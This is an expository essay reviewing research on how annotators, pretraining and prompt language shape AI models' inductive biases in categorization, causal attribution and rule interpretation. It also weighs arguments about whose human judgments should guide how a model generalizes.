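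Ali and colleagues ran something close to an experiment that changes only the annotators, which could separate the two influences. For each of seven models, they trained separate copies on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, from liberals and conservatives, and from White and Black participants. Training on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than training on men's. Training on ratings from liberals or White participants produced answers that scored higher for emotional awareness than training on ratings from conservatives or Black participants. The differences were about 3 to 5 percentage points.

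The pool of annotators can therefore affect a model's behaviour. But each participant rated only five of 1,761 responses, so the groups rated different sets, which could explain part of the difference between the models trained on their ratings. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but if its scoring of emotional awareness is closer to that of liberal or White raters, models trained on those raters' ratings would score higher for that reason alone.

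Training on one group's toxicity ratings also did not reliably change the model's emotional awareness, nor did training on emotional awareness ratings reliably change toxicity. If annotators pass on a general style, we would expect it to appear in questions unlike the ones they rated. But toxicity and emotional awareness may be too different for this to be a fair test of a style such as matching by kind.

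In a better test, researchers would recruit two pools of annotators who generalize differently about invented objects. Using invented objects would reduce the effect of differences in experience. Both pools would compare the same answers, in the same language and with the same instructions. The researchers would then train identical copies of a model on each pool's comparisons and test them on new objects and new kinds of question. They would need several copies for each pool to see how much the results vary by chance.

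The starting model should favour neither kind of answer. *BA-DPO* (2026) takes this precaution in a study of a different bias, using a starting model that signs its answers equally often with names from each group. Any imbalance after training must then come from the preference stage. Repeating the experiment with starting models that favour one kind of answer or the other would show how much the annotators can change.

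Nobody appears to have run this experiment for categorization, causal attribution or similarity. A version for vision models would be fairly cheap, because researchers could keep the same teacher, pictures and students and have a different population choose the odd ones out. At the rate paid for THINGS, collecting another 5.5 million choices, the original total including those later discarded, would cost about $28,000 in payments to workers. Researchers would need to add sets such as a cow, a chicken and some grass, because random sets seldom make people choose between pairing an animal with another animal and pairing it with its food. If the choices of a population that paired the cow with the grass produced students that also paired unfamiliar animals with their food, the students would have learned that population's way of generalizing and not just its answers.

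## Whether language models reason like one population

Researchers can also give finished models the tests that psychologists give people. If a model consistently answers like one population, it probably picked up that population's habits at some stage of training. Most of the models tested are now one to three years old, and a result for one model often doesn't hold for the next.

### A model among 31 populations

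In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues objected that researchers call language models human-like without saying which humans. They gave OpenAI's GPT 20 sets of three words to pair, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", where "hair" and "beard" are the taxonomic match. They ran the test 1,100 times and compared GPT's average with the averages of 31 human populations. It was closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

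The 1,100 runs all come from one model, so they are not like answers from 1,100 people. They show precisely how that model responded to 20 triads, but not how it would respond to other triads. The choice of triads matters because Carstensen and colleagues found that people's answers varied far more consistently with the triad than with the person.

The human data are also narrower than they look. In 30 of the 31 populations, people took the test on yourmorals.org, a website where volunteers complete psychological questionnaires. The exception was the Mapuche, an Indigenous people of South America, whom researchers interviewed individually with a similar test. The website's volunteers are probably more educated and more used to questionnaires than most people in their countries. The model therefore resembled Dutch visitors to one website, who may not be typical of the Netherlands.

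The best-known figure from the study is a correlation of −0.70 between a country's cultural distance from the United States and how closely GPT's answers resembled those of its people. The figure comes from the World Values Survey, which asks about subjects such as religion, trust and politics, although the abstract attaches it to cognitive tasks. The survey data covered 94,278 people in 65 countries, 49 of which had a measure of cultural distance. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan. This is good evidence about the opinions GPT expressed, which are not the same as inductive biases. Even on the survey, Atari and colleagues describe GPT as an outlier that merely came closest to Western countries.

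They also asked GPT to list ten ways an average person might describe themselves. It mostly listed personal characteristics, such as being athletic, whereas people in many less WEIRD societies would mention family relationships and social roles. Because the question was about other people, the answers show what kind of person GPT treats as average rather than how it reasons.

Atari and colleagues thought the training data were the most likely cause but did not test this. In IT Brief Australia's *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (2026), Atari says a follow-up with newer models and Spanish translations of the questions gave largely the same results. The follow-up repeated the values survey, so we don't know whether the triad result still holds.

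### The same questions in English and Chinese

Using Spanish made little difference to the models' values, but using Chinese seems to have changed how some models explain and predict events. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) compared how GPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, each answered in Chinese and in English. Both gave more holistic answers in Chinese and more analytic ones in English.

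*A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes tests in which GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 each did every task 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese. Three of the tasks concerned cognitive style. When rating how much someone's behaviour came from their personality or their environment, the models put more weight on the environment in Chinese. They also rated change as more likely in Chinese, such as two kindergarteners who fight becoming lovers as adults. In the third task, the models were more likely in English to accept as valid arguments such as "all things made of plants are healthy; cigarettes are made of plants; so cigarettes are healthy".

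The questions about behaviour and change test inductive bias, because more than one answer fits the facts given. The cigarette argument does not test it, because its conclusion follows from its premises. None of the tasks used triads.

Language also affected the models' advice. In an example from MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, GPT chose between two insurance slogans, leaning towards the one about "your family's future" in Chinese and the one about "your future" in English. The models' English answers moved closer to their Chinese ones when the prompt told them they were an average person born and living in China.

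Sun and Wang (2025) tried to reproduce these results in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, using four American models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4) and four Chinese ones (DeepSeek V3, ERNIE 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen3). Lu and colleagues had not released their questions, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones, with 30 to 60 items in each main experiment instead of 4 to 12. On average across the eight models, language made no reliable difference in any of the four experiments. On attribution, Qwen3 gave clearly higher ratings in Chinese, GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5 gave slightly lower ones, and the other five models' ratings hardly changed.

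Sun and Wang's study is the better test of whether the effect is general, because it used more models and more questions. But several features of its attribution experiment could have hidden an effect. According to their summary, they told models to respond as an "average Chinese person". Lu and colleagues had found that a very similar instruction made answers in English resemble those in Chinese, so the instruction could have removed the difference Sun and Wang were looking for.

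Sun and Wang's published sample instructions also told models to use only what the scenario stated, without assuming other details, and to give a neutral rating if there wasn't enough detail. But an inductive bias shows in what someone assumes beyond the facts they are given. If Ruth, the manager who suspected that the late worker was careless, had received these instructions, she too might have given a neutral rating, which would have hidden her suspicion.

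The analysis may also have hidden a shift. Each of the 30 scenarios came with four statements to rate, and the reported significance levels match a test on all 120 ratings together. Suppose a model rates personal causes at 5 and situational causes at 3 in English, and does the reverse in Chinese. Its average is 4 in both languages, even though it favors a different kind of cause in each. Sun and Wang could have avoided this problem by reversing the scores for one kind of statement.

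Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, does not explain the conflict, because Sun and Wang list it as zero for both studies. At zero, a model gives almost the same answer every time. If the listing is right, the 100 runs in each language added little information, and Lu and colleagues' results rest mainly on a few questions per task. The models' behavior may also have changed between the studies, since Sun and Wang used newer versions of both GPT and ERNIE.

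Their reply therefore makes it doubtful that language has a large effect across models, but it doesn't show that the original result for GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 was an accident. Neither study used triads, so the two studies don't settle whether language changes how models match things.

### An American and a Chinese model

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) included triads in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*. They gave eight tasks to an American and a Chinese system, in English and in Chinese, with 100 runs for each combination. The systems were GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 for the text tasks.

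One task described an employee who, much like the warehouse worker, was consistently late. The models rated ten possible reasons from 1 to 7. In Chinese, they gave lower ratings to individual causes (4.68 against 4.74) and higher ratings to collective ones (3.05 against 2.93). These shifts are in the same direction as the differences between Chinese and American people, but they are very small. For individual causes, only ERNIE's ratings changed reliably.

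On the triads, Hu and colleagues report no effect of language, because the average scores were 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English. Higher scores mean more thematic choices. They also report ERNIE's scores separately, from which we can work out GPT-4o's:

| | Prompts in Chinese | Prompts in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.90 | 7.30 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 5.30 | 6.78 |
| Average | 7.10 | 7.04 |

Language clearly affected both models, but in opposite directions. GPT-4o made more thematic choices in Chinese, as students from mainland China do. ERNIE made fewer in Chinese, although a Chinese company developed it and trained it on a great deal of Chinese text.

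GPT-4o was also the more thematic model in both languages, which is surprising for an American model if models inherit their developers' culture. It seems to conflict with the 2023 result, too, in which an earlier GPT resembled northern Europeans. The choice of triads may partly explain this. Hu and colleagues used "seagull", "sky" and "dog", for example, and few people anywhere would find a seagull and a dog closely related. A test with many such weak taxonomic pairs would make almost any model look thematic.

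Comparing one American model, GPT-4o, with one Chinese model, ERNIE, can't show what difference the country makes, because the two differ in many other ways. Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, found a more conventional pattern with versions 3.5 and 4 of ChatGPT and ErnieBot. The American and Chinese models' answers to multiple-choice questions largely reflected the values and cognitive tendencies of their own training cultures. Tan and colleagues tested older models and used established psychological scales, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

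Statistics designed for people can also exaggerate differences between models. ERNIE rated collective causes 0.36 points higher than GPT-4o did on the seven-point scale, a difference of 1.14 standard deviations, which psychologists would call very large. But the standard deviation here measures how much one model's answers vary between runs, which is often far less than people vary. For the same reason, Lu and colleagues' description of their effects as medium to large should be read with caution.

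Hu and colleagues conclude that the models have a "machine culture", meaning regularities that come from how developers build and train them and that match no human culture. Results from some of the other tasks support this. The American image generator, DALL-E 3, drew landscapes with more objects and higher horizons than the Chinese one, which is the reverse of the difference between people. When asked how often it would ideally feel various calm, pleasant emotions, ERNIE in English gave the maximum rating in all 100 runs, though people don't all want to feel calm all the time. Hu and colleagues attribute such answers to training on human feedback, but they didn't test the models as they were before that training.

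Models reflect differences between human populations better when they describe pictures. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined whether captions in Japanese and English began with the background or with an object. People give the background more prominence in Japanese descriptions than in English ones, and larger models such as GPT-4o came closer to this pattern. Some models kept an English style even when writing in Japanese. GPT-4o judged the captions, including its own, but its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators.

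How much the prompt's language matters seems to depend heavily on the task. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) covers nine languages and reports that the prompt's language explained less than 0.2% of the variation in how acceptable models judged people's actions to be.

### Which plate is "that" plate?

In *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026) tested how GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 Max understand "this" and "that". They compared these 2025 models, the newest in this group of studies, with 320 native speakers of English and Chinese, 80 of whom took the version of the test described here.

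In one scene, two people stand at opposite ends of a long table, with a plate of fruit near each of them and one in the middle. One person says "eat that plate of fruit", and someone does so. The participant, who plays one of the two people, then says which plates still have fruit. If "that" means the plate farthest from the speaker, the other two still have fruit.

Most English speakers read "that" in this way when they were the speaker, while Chinese speakers were divided over which end it meant. Chinese speakers were better at taking the other person's point of view. The table shows how often people and models gave the answer that fits the usual meanings of the words:

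| | You say "that", in English | You say "that", in Chinese | Other person says "this", in English | Other person says "this", in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81.5% | 52% | 62.5% | 86% |
| GPT-5.1 | 30% | 24% | 60% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 6% | 48% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 10% | 36% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Max | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the other person was speaking, GPT-5.1's answers were the closest to people's, and they changed with language in the same direction. No model came close to people when "you" said "that". Gemini's figures for that case slightly understate its similarity to people, because it often named the plate near the speaker and left out only the middle one.

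Wang and colleagues conclude that the models show no cultural differences and reason in an English-centred way. The claim of no cultural differences fits Gemini, but Claude's answers changed a great deal between the languages without becoming more like those of Chinese speakers. The claim of English-centred reasoning is doubtful because the models did not answer like English speakers either.

Many of the models' answers were also plain mistakes. The models often said that all three plates still had fruit, although someone had just eaten one. Qwen3 Max did this in 54% to 84% of cases, depending on the scene and language, while people almost never did. This mistake doesn't show how a model interprets "that". These models' answers matched neither population's, but some of the mismatch probably reflects poor reasoning, which later models may have overcome.

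### Fewer concepts after alignment

People within a population also differ from one another, as they did over what penguins are like. A model could match a population's average and still miss this variety. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested whether models reproduce it, and whether alignment, meaning further training on preferences between answers, reduces it. They compared five pairs of fairly small open models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama 2 families. One model in each pair had been aligned, and the other had been aligned less or not at all.

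In one study, researchers imitated a population by running each model many times, sometimes with a description of a person, such as their age, job and hometown, and sometimes with unrelated text. In one test, they asked the model twice which colour it associated with a word. If a person's two answers are more similar to each other than to other people's answers, the population contains distinct associations. If they are no more similar, everyone may share the same loose association. People scored 15.82 on a measure of this variety. Every model scored lower, and alignment reduced the models' scores by about 0.5 on average.

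The other test used similarity judgments, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Murthy and colleagues used the clustering method that Marti and colleagues had applied to people to estimate the chance that a population held more than one concept of a word. The estimate for people was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. Most models scored lower, and alignment reduced their estimates by about 8 percentage points on average. Unlike people, the models did not show more variety about politicians than about animals.

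Giving a model unrelated or scrambled text increased the variety of its answers more than giving it descriptions of people did. Much of the variety was therefore probably noise, and asking these models to answer as different people would not have reproduced the differences between real people.

We can learn little about human annotators from these results, because in four of the five pairs the preferences came from other AI models. Llama 2 was the only model whose aligned version had learned from human feedback, and its unaligned version gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues had to leave it out. All the tests were in English, and the aligned models could have lost variety without moving towards any particular population.

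### One population, a mixture or neither

If language models had acquired one population's style of reasoning, we would expect related models to resemble that population across different tests and languages. The opinions GPT models express roughly fit this pattern, since they have stayed close to those of Western countries, but the ways the models match things and explain behaviour do not. An early GPT's choices resembled those of northern Europeans on one set of triads, while GPT-4o's choices on another set were strongly thematic, and more so in Chinese.

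These results fit an unstable mixture better than a single population. A model trained on text from many populations could learn several ways of generalizing, and which one appears could depend on the language, the wording and the items. People's answers also changed with the language of the triads and with the wording of a question about floating wood, so this instability alone doesn't make models unlike people.

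But a mixture of human styles doesn't explain why ERNIE becomes less thematic in Chinese, or why models count a plate that someone has just emptied. The models' reasoning is probably best described as an unstable mixture of human habits, along with some answers that no population would give. This judgment is tentative because the studies used different models and questions, and most tested only English and Chinese.

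A developer would therefore learn little from a single score about whose reasoning style a model shares. A more useful test would give the same large set of triads to the model and to people in several countries, each in their own language. It would compare the answers triad by triad, because two groups can make the same number of thematic choices but on different triads.

### Pretraining or annotators

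Pretraining explains the changes between languages more easily than annotators do. A single group of annotators who preferred taxonomic answers would tend to push a model toward them in every language. Using triads, Le and colleagues found that text differs between languages in roughly the way that would produce these changes. However, developers may use different annotators for different languages, and ERNIE shifts in the opposite direction from what a simple account based on Chinese text would predict.

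Post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, can nevertheless override what a model learned before. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism, with separate training for each side of six values. When trained on example answers, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions, even if they had initially leaned the other way. The preference extended to work and family, which the training had left out, and to answers in the models' own words.

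With more training, the models also became worse at taking the opposite side when prompted to. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which answer expressed that side. This could affect attempts to correct a model's style with an instruction such as "answer as a person living in China", which worked on GPT-4.

Dierking and colleagues changed only the post-training, so their results are much stronger evidence of causation than comparisons between finished models. But nearly all their training runs pushed the model consistently in one direction, whereas annotators usually disagree with one another. The experiments also concerned values, and a model might not learn to match a carrot with peas as readily as it learns to favour personal choice.

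Post-training can also narrow a model before the stage where people compare answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two lines of models, called Think and Instruct, through the same three stages. Think lost most of its variety while learning from example answers, and Instruct lost most of its variety while learning from preferences. If the first stage has already removed one way of answering, a broader pool of annotators at the preference stage may see few answers of that kind to choose.

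Pretraining is therefore the more likely source of the habits that models show in these tests, while post-training probably determines how many of those habits remain easy to bring out. None of these studies isolates the effect of human annotators on categorization or attribution. Researchers could start to isolate it by giving a model the same triads after each stage of its training. If the model's share of thematic choices changed only after training on human comparisons, the annotators would be a much more likely cause.

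## Arguments about whose way of generalizing should count

Developers influence how a model generalizes by choosing its training text, its annotators and its tests. Evidence about how people and models differ can't settle whose judgments they ought to use. The case for treating this as a choice that needs justifying is an argument with four premises:

1. Anyone or anything that generalizes from examples needs an inductive bias.
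2. Populations differ in some of their inductive biases.
3. A system that developers train or test to match people's judgments takes on some of the biases behind those judgments.
4. For some tasks, no fact independent of people settles which generalization is right.

If all four are true, choosing an annotator pool for such a task favours some people's way of generalizing over others', and the developer can't say that facts about the world settled the choice. The developer therefore owes people a reason for it. Someone could accept all this and still think the best pool is a small group of experts.

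### Does the choice of people matter?

A critic could accept that generalizing needs a bias but deny that it matters whose bias is used. The no-free-lunch theorem averages over every possible distribution of data, and we live in only one world. If one bias suits that world best, capable systems may acquire it from a lot of data, whoever their annotators are. This is a fair reply to the view that all biases are equally good, but it is weaker against the argument here, because a person's request often supplies a single example, and no amount of text about the world reveals which features of that example the person had in mind.

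There are doubts about how well the evidence that populations differ replicates, and about what kind of difference it reveals. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) reject the idea that some societies care less in general about what a wrongdoer was thinking. In many parts of Madagascar, people believe that incest brings failed crops and deaths whether or not the couple knew they were related. But the same people distinguish clearly between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and breaking it on purpose. Barrett and Saxe also revisit a 2016 study of intentions in ten societies by Clark Barrett and colleagues. In that study, differences in how severely societies judged particular kinds of wrongdoing accounted for about twice as much variation as differences in how much weight they gave to intention overall.

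If Barrett and Saxe are right, it is a mistake to call a whole population indifferent to intentions, and perhaps also a mistake to call one holistic. The argument still holds as long as people differ on the task a developer is collecting labels for. But the developer would have to check each task for differences rather than infer them from where the annotators live.

A developer might also reply that annotators have little influence, since pretraining probably explains more of a model's habits than they do. But pretraining text also comes from some people and not others, and tests have an effect too. If a company trains ten models and releases the one that best matches an answer key, the people who wrote the key have influenced the released system, even if no annotator took part in its training.

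The question annotators are asked also matters. *Judging facts, judging norms* compares two ways of labelling the same items, such as photographs of dogs under an invented pet policy for an apartment building. Annotators either say whether a dog has certain features, from which researchers work out whether it breaks the policy, or say directly whether it breaks the policy. The paper concludes that developers need to label data differently when a model will judge people.

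### Is there always a right answer?

The premise that some tasks have no answer independent of people is the most open to dispute. A critic can say that some things really are alike, and that the success of our predictions proves it. The philosopher W. V. Quine made a version of this argument in "Natural Kinds" (1969). He accepted Goodman's point that seeing green emeralds isn't enough by itself to justify expecting more green ones. He thought people manage to predict well because they are born with a sense of which things are similar. Natural selection explains why this sense works so well, since creatures whose predictions kept failing tended to die before they could reproduce. Science then improves on it. For example, biologists group the marsupial mouse with the kangaroo, even though it looks more like an ordinary mouse.

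Quine's account explains why nearly everyone expects emeralds to stay green, and it gives us reason to expect broad agreement about whatever affected our ancestors' survival. But it doesn't favour one way of extending "dax" over the other, because people who depended on cattle needed to know both which animals were alike and where cattle could graze. Even for the marsupial mouse, the right grouping depends on the purpose. A biologist tracing its ancestry should group it with the kangaroo, while someone choosing the size of a trap should group it with the ordinary mouse, and both groupings rest on facts.

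Some writers think the premise doesn't go far enough. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, criticize the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They reject the assumption for factual questions as well as moral ones, because communities have different norms about what counts as good evidence.

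This claim is stronger than the argument needs, and it is hard to defend for every factual question. One community may trust its elders and another may trust biopsies, but that does not affect whether a tumour will spread. Leibo and colleagues themselves accept that better information can resolve some disagreements.

A moral realist, who believes in objective moral facts, could object that questions about blame have right answers too. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, replies that finding the true moral theory wouldn't be enough. People hold different but reasonable beliefs about value, and we probably couldn't persuade them all by evidence and argument. Building one theory into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reject it. A developer needs some other reason for choosing one group's judgments, whether there are no moral facts or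 just none that everyone affected could recognize.

How strong a reason the developer needs depends on the task, and it differs a lot between a medical prediction, an everyday instruction and a judgment of blame.

### Predicting whether a mole is cancerous

Two dermatologists, Ines and Omar, examine the same 100 patients, ten of whom turn out to have skin cancer. Ines relies mostly on what a mole looks like, and Omar gives more weight to the patient's age and history of sunburn. Ines flags 15 moles and Omar flags 40:

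| | Cancers found | Cancers missed | Harmless moles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Omar | 9 | 1 | 31 |

It seems that a program should follow whichever bias predicts best, whoever holds it. The philosopher Stephen Stich defended a more general view of this kind in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). He argued that people may reason in very different ways, and that we should judge a way of reasoning by how well it gets people what they value, rather than by whether it fits our intuitions about good reasoning. On this view, a program that beat both doctors wouldn't need to generalize like either of them.

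But the table doesn't show which doctor is better. If missing a cancer is as bad as *m* unnecessary biopsies, then Ines's mistakes are as bad as 3*m* + 8 unnecessary biopsies, and Omar's are as bad as *m* + 31. Omar does better if *m* is more than 11.5, and Ines does better if it is less. The biopsies show which moles were cancerous, but people have to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. The patients have a strong claim to be asked, since both kinds harm them.

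Goodman's puzzle also arises when the patients change. Two biases that predicted equally well for one clinic's patients may give different predictions for patients elsewhere whose skin is much darker, and we can't tell from the old records which to trust. Until results come in from the new patients, the developer has to judge which differences between the patients matter.

Experts have their best claim in cases like this one, because dermatologists can learn from biopsies whether they were right. Neither a majority of the public nor a patient who feels sure that a mole is harmless has a comparable claim. But experts with different training can disagree, as taxonomists and park workers did about diseases of trees, and we need a record of outcomes to decide which of them to follow.

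### What capable learners might agree on

Some researchers hope that the choice of people will matter less as AI improves, because capable learners will all arrive at much the same concepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. To predict how hard a tank of gas will push on a piston, we need to know the temperature, volume and amount of gas, but not the position of every molecule. Wentworth proposes that in much of the world, similarly, only a small part of the information about a thing is relevant far away from it, so a wide range of minds will find the same few summaries useful. If "tree" is one of them, an AI system could share the concept with us without copying any particular group's judgments.

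Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis (2024) makes a similar claim about neural networks. As networks grow, their representations become more alike, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. Huh and colleagues suggest this happens because the networks are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging towards.

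*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that part of the apparent convergence may come from how researchers measure it. Many measures give even unrelated networks a score above zero, and this chance score rises with the number of values in each representation. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so larger networks are more likely to have a pair that matches well by chance.

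To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that pictures in one network no longer corresponded to their own captions in the other, and counted only similarity that exceeded what the shuffled data usually produced. Measures of overall structure then lost most of their upward trend, but a measure of local structure kept it, so the networks agreed on which items were close together but not on how close they were. The local measure is the average overlap between each item's *k* nearest neighbours in the two networks. With *n* items, unrelated networks would have an average overlap of *k*/(*n* − 1), which is 1% for 1,001 items and ten neighbours.

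Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting a best match taken over many layers can itself remove the trend. They regard convergence in overall structure as an open question.

Agreement between models about near neighbours wouldn't settle whether a cow goes with a chicken or with grass. A cow's nearest neighbours are probably bulls and calves for everyone. The chicken and the grass are both further away, where the evidence for convergence is weaker. Lewis and colleagues found a similar pattern across human languages. Networks also learn from overlapping collections of text and pictures, so they may agree partly because they have picked up the same people's habits. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns against inferring a single underlying reality from agreement between models, since some of that agreement may rest on spurious correlations.

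Even if learners converged completely on the same concepts, they would still have to choose which ones to apply. A learner with a perfect understanding of farms would know that cows are animals and that cows eat grass. If someone asked it what goes with a cow, it would still have to work out which fact the person cared about. Shared concepts would greatly help with predicting cancer or understanding an instruction, but they wouldn't determine what the speaker meant.

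### "Remove anything like this"

Someone holds up a candy wrapper in front of a household robot, points to a cluttered table and says "remove anything like this". On the table are another wrapper, an apple core, a foil strip of tablets, a receipt and a phone. Gabriel distinguishes six things with which an AI system could align, and in this case they can lead to different actions:

| The robot aligns with | What it might do |
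|---|---|
| Instructions | Remove whatever resembles the wrapper, including the shiny strip of tablets |
| Expressed intentions | Remove the other wrapper and the apple core, because the speaker meant rubbish |
| Revealed preferences | Remove the kinds of things the speaker has thrown away before |
| Informed preferences | Keep the receipt, because the speaker doesn't yet know that the item is faulty |
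| Interests | Keep the tablets, even if the speaker meant to throw them out, because the speaker needs them |
| Values | Keep the phone, because it belongs to a flatmate |

The case for the user's way of generalizing is strongest when the user has a particular meaning in mind. If the user meant rubbish, a robot that removes shiny things has made a mistake, even if most people would have grouped the objects by appearance. The right answer depends on what this one user meant, so the most useful annotators are those who are best at working that out, whether or not they are typical of the public.

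Instructions like this used to seem much harder for machines to follow. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) discusses a 2016 example of a cleaning robot that has to treat stray candy wrappers differently from stray phones. Researchers expected to have to write this kind of common sense into the robot's goal. Language models have already learned that a phone is more likely than a wrapper to belong to someone, so we can just tell one to behave as a human janitor would.

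Janitors have different habits, though, and people differ on what counts as rubbish. Someone who makes compost might want to keep the apple core. How people categorize an object also depends on context. Ilievski and colleagues cite an experiment by the linguist William Labov in which the same vessel could count as a bowl if people thought of soup, or a vase if they thought of flowers.

Watching the speaker's behaviour would help the robot learn how the speaker generalizes, but the robot would still need an inductive bias to generalize from what it saw. As Gabriel notes, many goals can explain the same behaviour. If the speaker has thrown away wrappers and apple cores, the goal could be to get rid of rubbish or to get rid of anything connected with food.

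The speaker may also not have thought about the receipt, in which case there is no intention to discover and the robot should ask. And the user isn't always the only person who counts. The flatmate who owns the phone, for example, would presumably want to be considered too. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider the preferences, goals and well-being of people other than the user.

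### Rules that many people must follow

A written rule is an instruction to many people at once, and its author is often not there to explain it. To apply it to a new case, someone can rely on its text or on its purpose. In an experiment by Engelmann, Hannikainen and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding rule enforcement using drift diffusion models*, a woman called Mary tells visitors that no one may wear shoes in her house, because she wants to keep it clean. The researchers asked 119 native English speakers whether various guests had violated the rule. The percentages below cover eight such rules:

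| Example of a guest | What the guest violates | Judged a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Wears muddy sneakers and dirties the carpet | Text and purpose | 95% |
| Wears new sneakers and leaves the floor clean | Text only | 65% |
| Walks barefoot and stains the carpet with blood | Purpose only | 26% |
| Walks barefoot and leaves the carpet clean | Neither | 4% |

Most people put the rule's text ahead of its purpose, but a large minority excused the guest in new sneakers. Participants understood the rule, since they agreed almost completely when its text and purpose led to the same verdict.

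This preference for text extends well beyond English speakers. In *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, Hannikainen and colleagues (2022) found it to be the dominant tendency in a survey covering 15 countries, although its strength varied markedly by country. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes one of their cases, a law meant to prevent accidents by punishing any driver whose breath contains a trace of alcohol. Driving after using mouthwash violates only the text of this law, while driving after taking ecstasy violates only its purpose.

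The countries differed because people's moral opinion of an act influenced whether they thought it broke the rule, and this influence was stronger in some countries than in others. The variation therefore isn't purely a difference in inductive bias. Someone who lets off the driver who used mouthwash may be inferring what lawmakers wanted, or may just think that punishing that driver would be unfair.

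Hannikainen and colleagues also found that people relied more on a rule's text when playing a game in which two players tried to coordinate their answers without communicating. People who disagree about a rule's purpose can still predict how others will read its words, so they can coordinate by following the text.

This result supports following the majority in some cases. When a rule governs strangers, it can matter more that everyone expects the same reading than that the reading is the best one. But a shared reading can be bad for a particular group. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) includes a case in which a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing people, and a blind man comes in with a well-trained guide dog. A strictly literal reading would be perfectly predictable, but it would keep him out. The majority of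 annotators may also disagree with the majority of the people who have to live with the rule.

Choosing legal experts would change the result again. In the study by Hannikainen and colleagues, legal experts were more inclined than other people to set aside their moral opinion of the act, so they followed the text more closely. This makes their judgments more predictable, but it isn't clearly an advantage for a chatbot helping housemates settle a dispute about shoes.

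Language models seem to combine text and purpose much as people do. Nunes and colleagues compared 115 people with four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on published cases and on new ones written after the models' training data ended. Both text and purpose influenced every model. The people and all four models gave slightly less weight to the text on the new cases than on the old ones. The models couldn't have shown this shift just by remembering published answers.

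However, the models' answers varied less than people's. People's ratings of a given case had an average standard deviation of 1.16, compared with about 0.6 for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, even though the researchers had adjusted each model's temperature to match human variation as closely as possible. Where people are divided over the guest in new sneakers, either model would tend to give about the same answer each time.

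Different models can also interpret the same rule differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used five models to judge whether responses complied with 56 rules. Most of the models leaned towards broad readings, but for 20 of the rules, the five failed to reach a unanimous judgment in more than half of the cases. A company that uses a model to enforce its rules is therefore choosing how to read them, even if it doesn't realize this.

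### A punch thrown by mistake

In one case from the ten-society study, a man in a crowded market punches a stranger because he wrongly but reasonably believes that his son is under attack. According to Barrett and Saxe, people in Los Angeles treated such a mistake as an almost complete excuse, but people in most of the other societies did not. In some, people judged the man to be as bad, or nearly as bad, as if he had known the truth. A chatbot that learned about blame from annotators in Los Angeles would probably tell the man that he had done little wrong, wherever he lived.

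Before choosing between these judgments, a developer should check that people were answering the same question. Barrett and Saxe cite a search of historical ethnographies that found relevant information on 38 societies. Sixteen had some rule of strict liability, under which people are liable for harm they cause regardless of intent. Barrett and Saxe note that these rules typically concern killings and often exist to compensate the victim's family. Many of the same societies still distinguish accidents from deliberate harm. Annotators might therefore agree that the man should pay for the stranger's injury and that he is not a bad person, but disagree if asked only whether he is "to blame".

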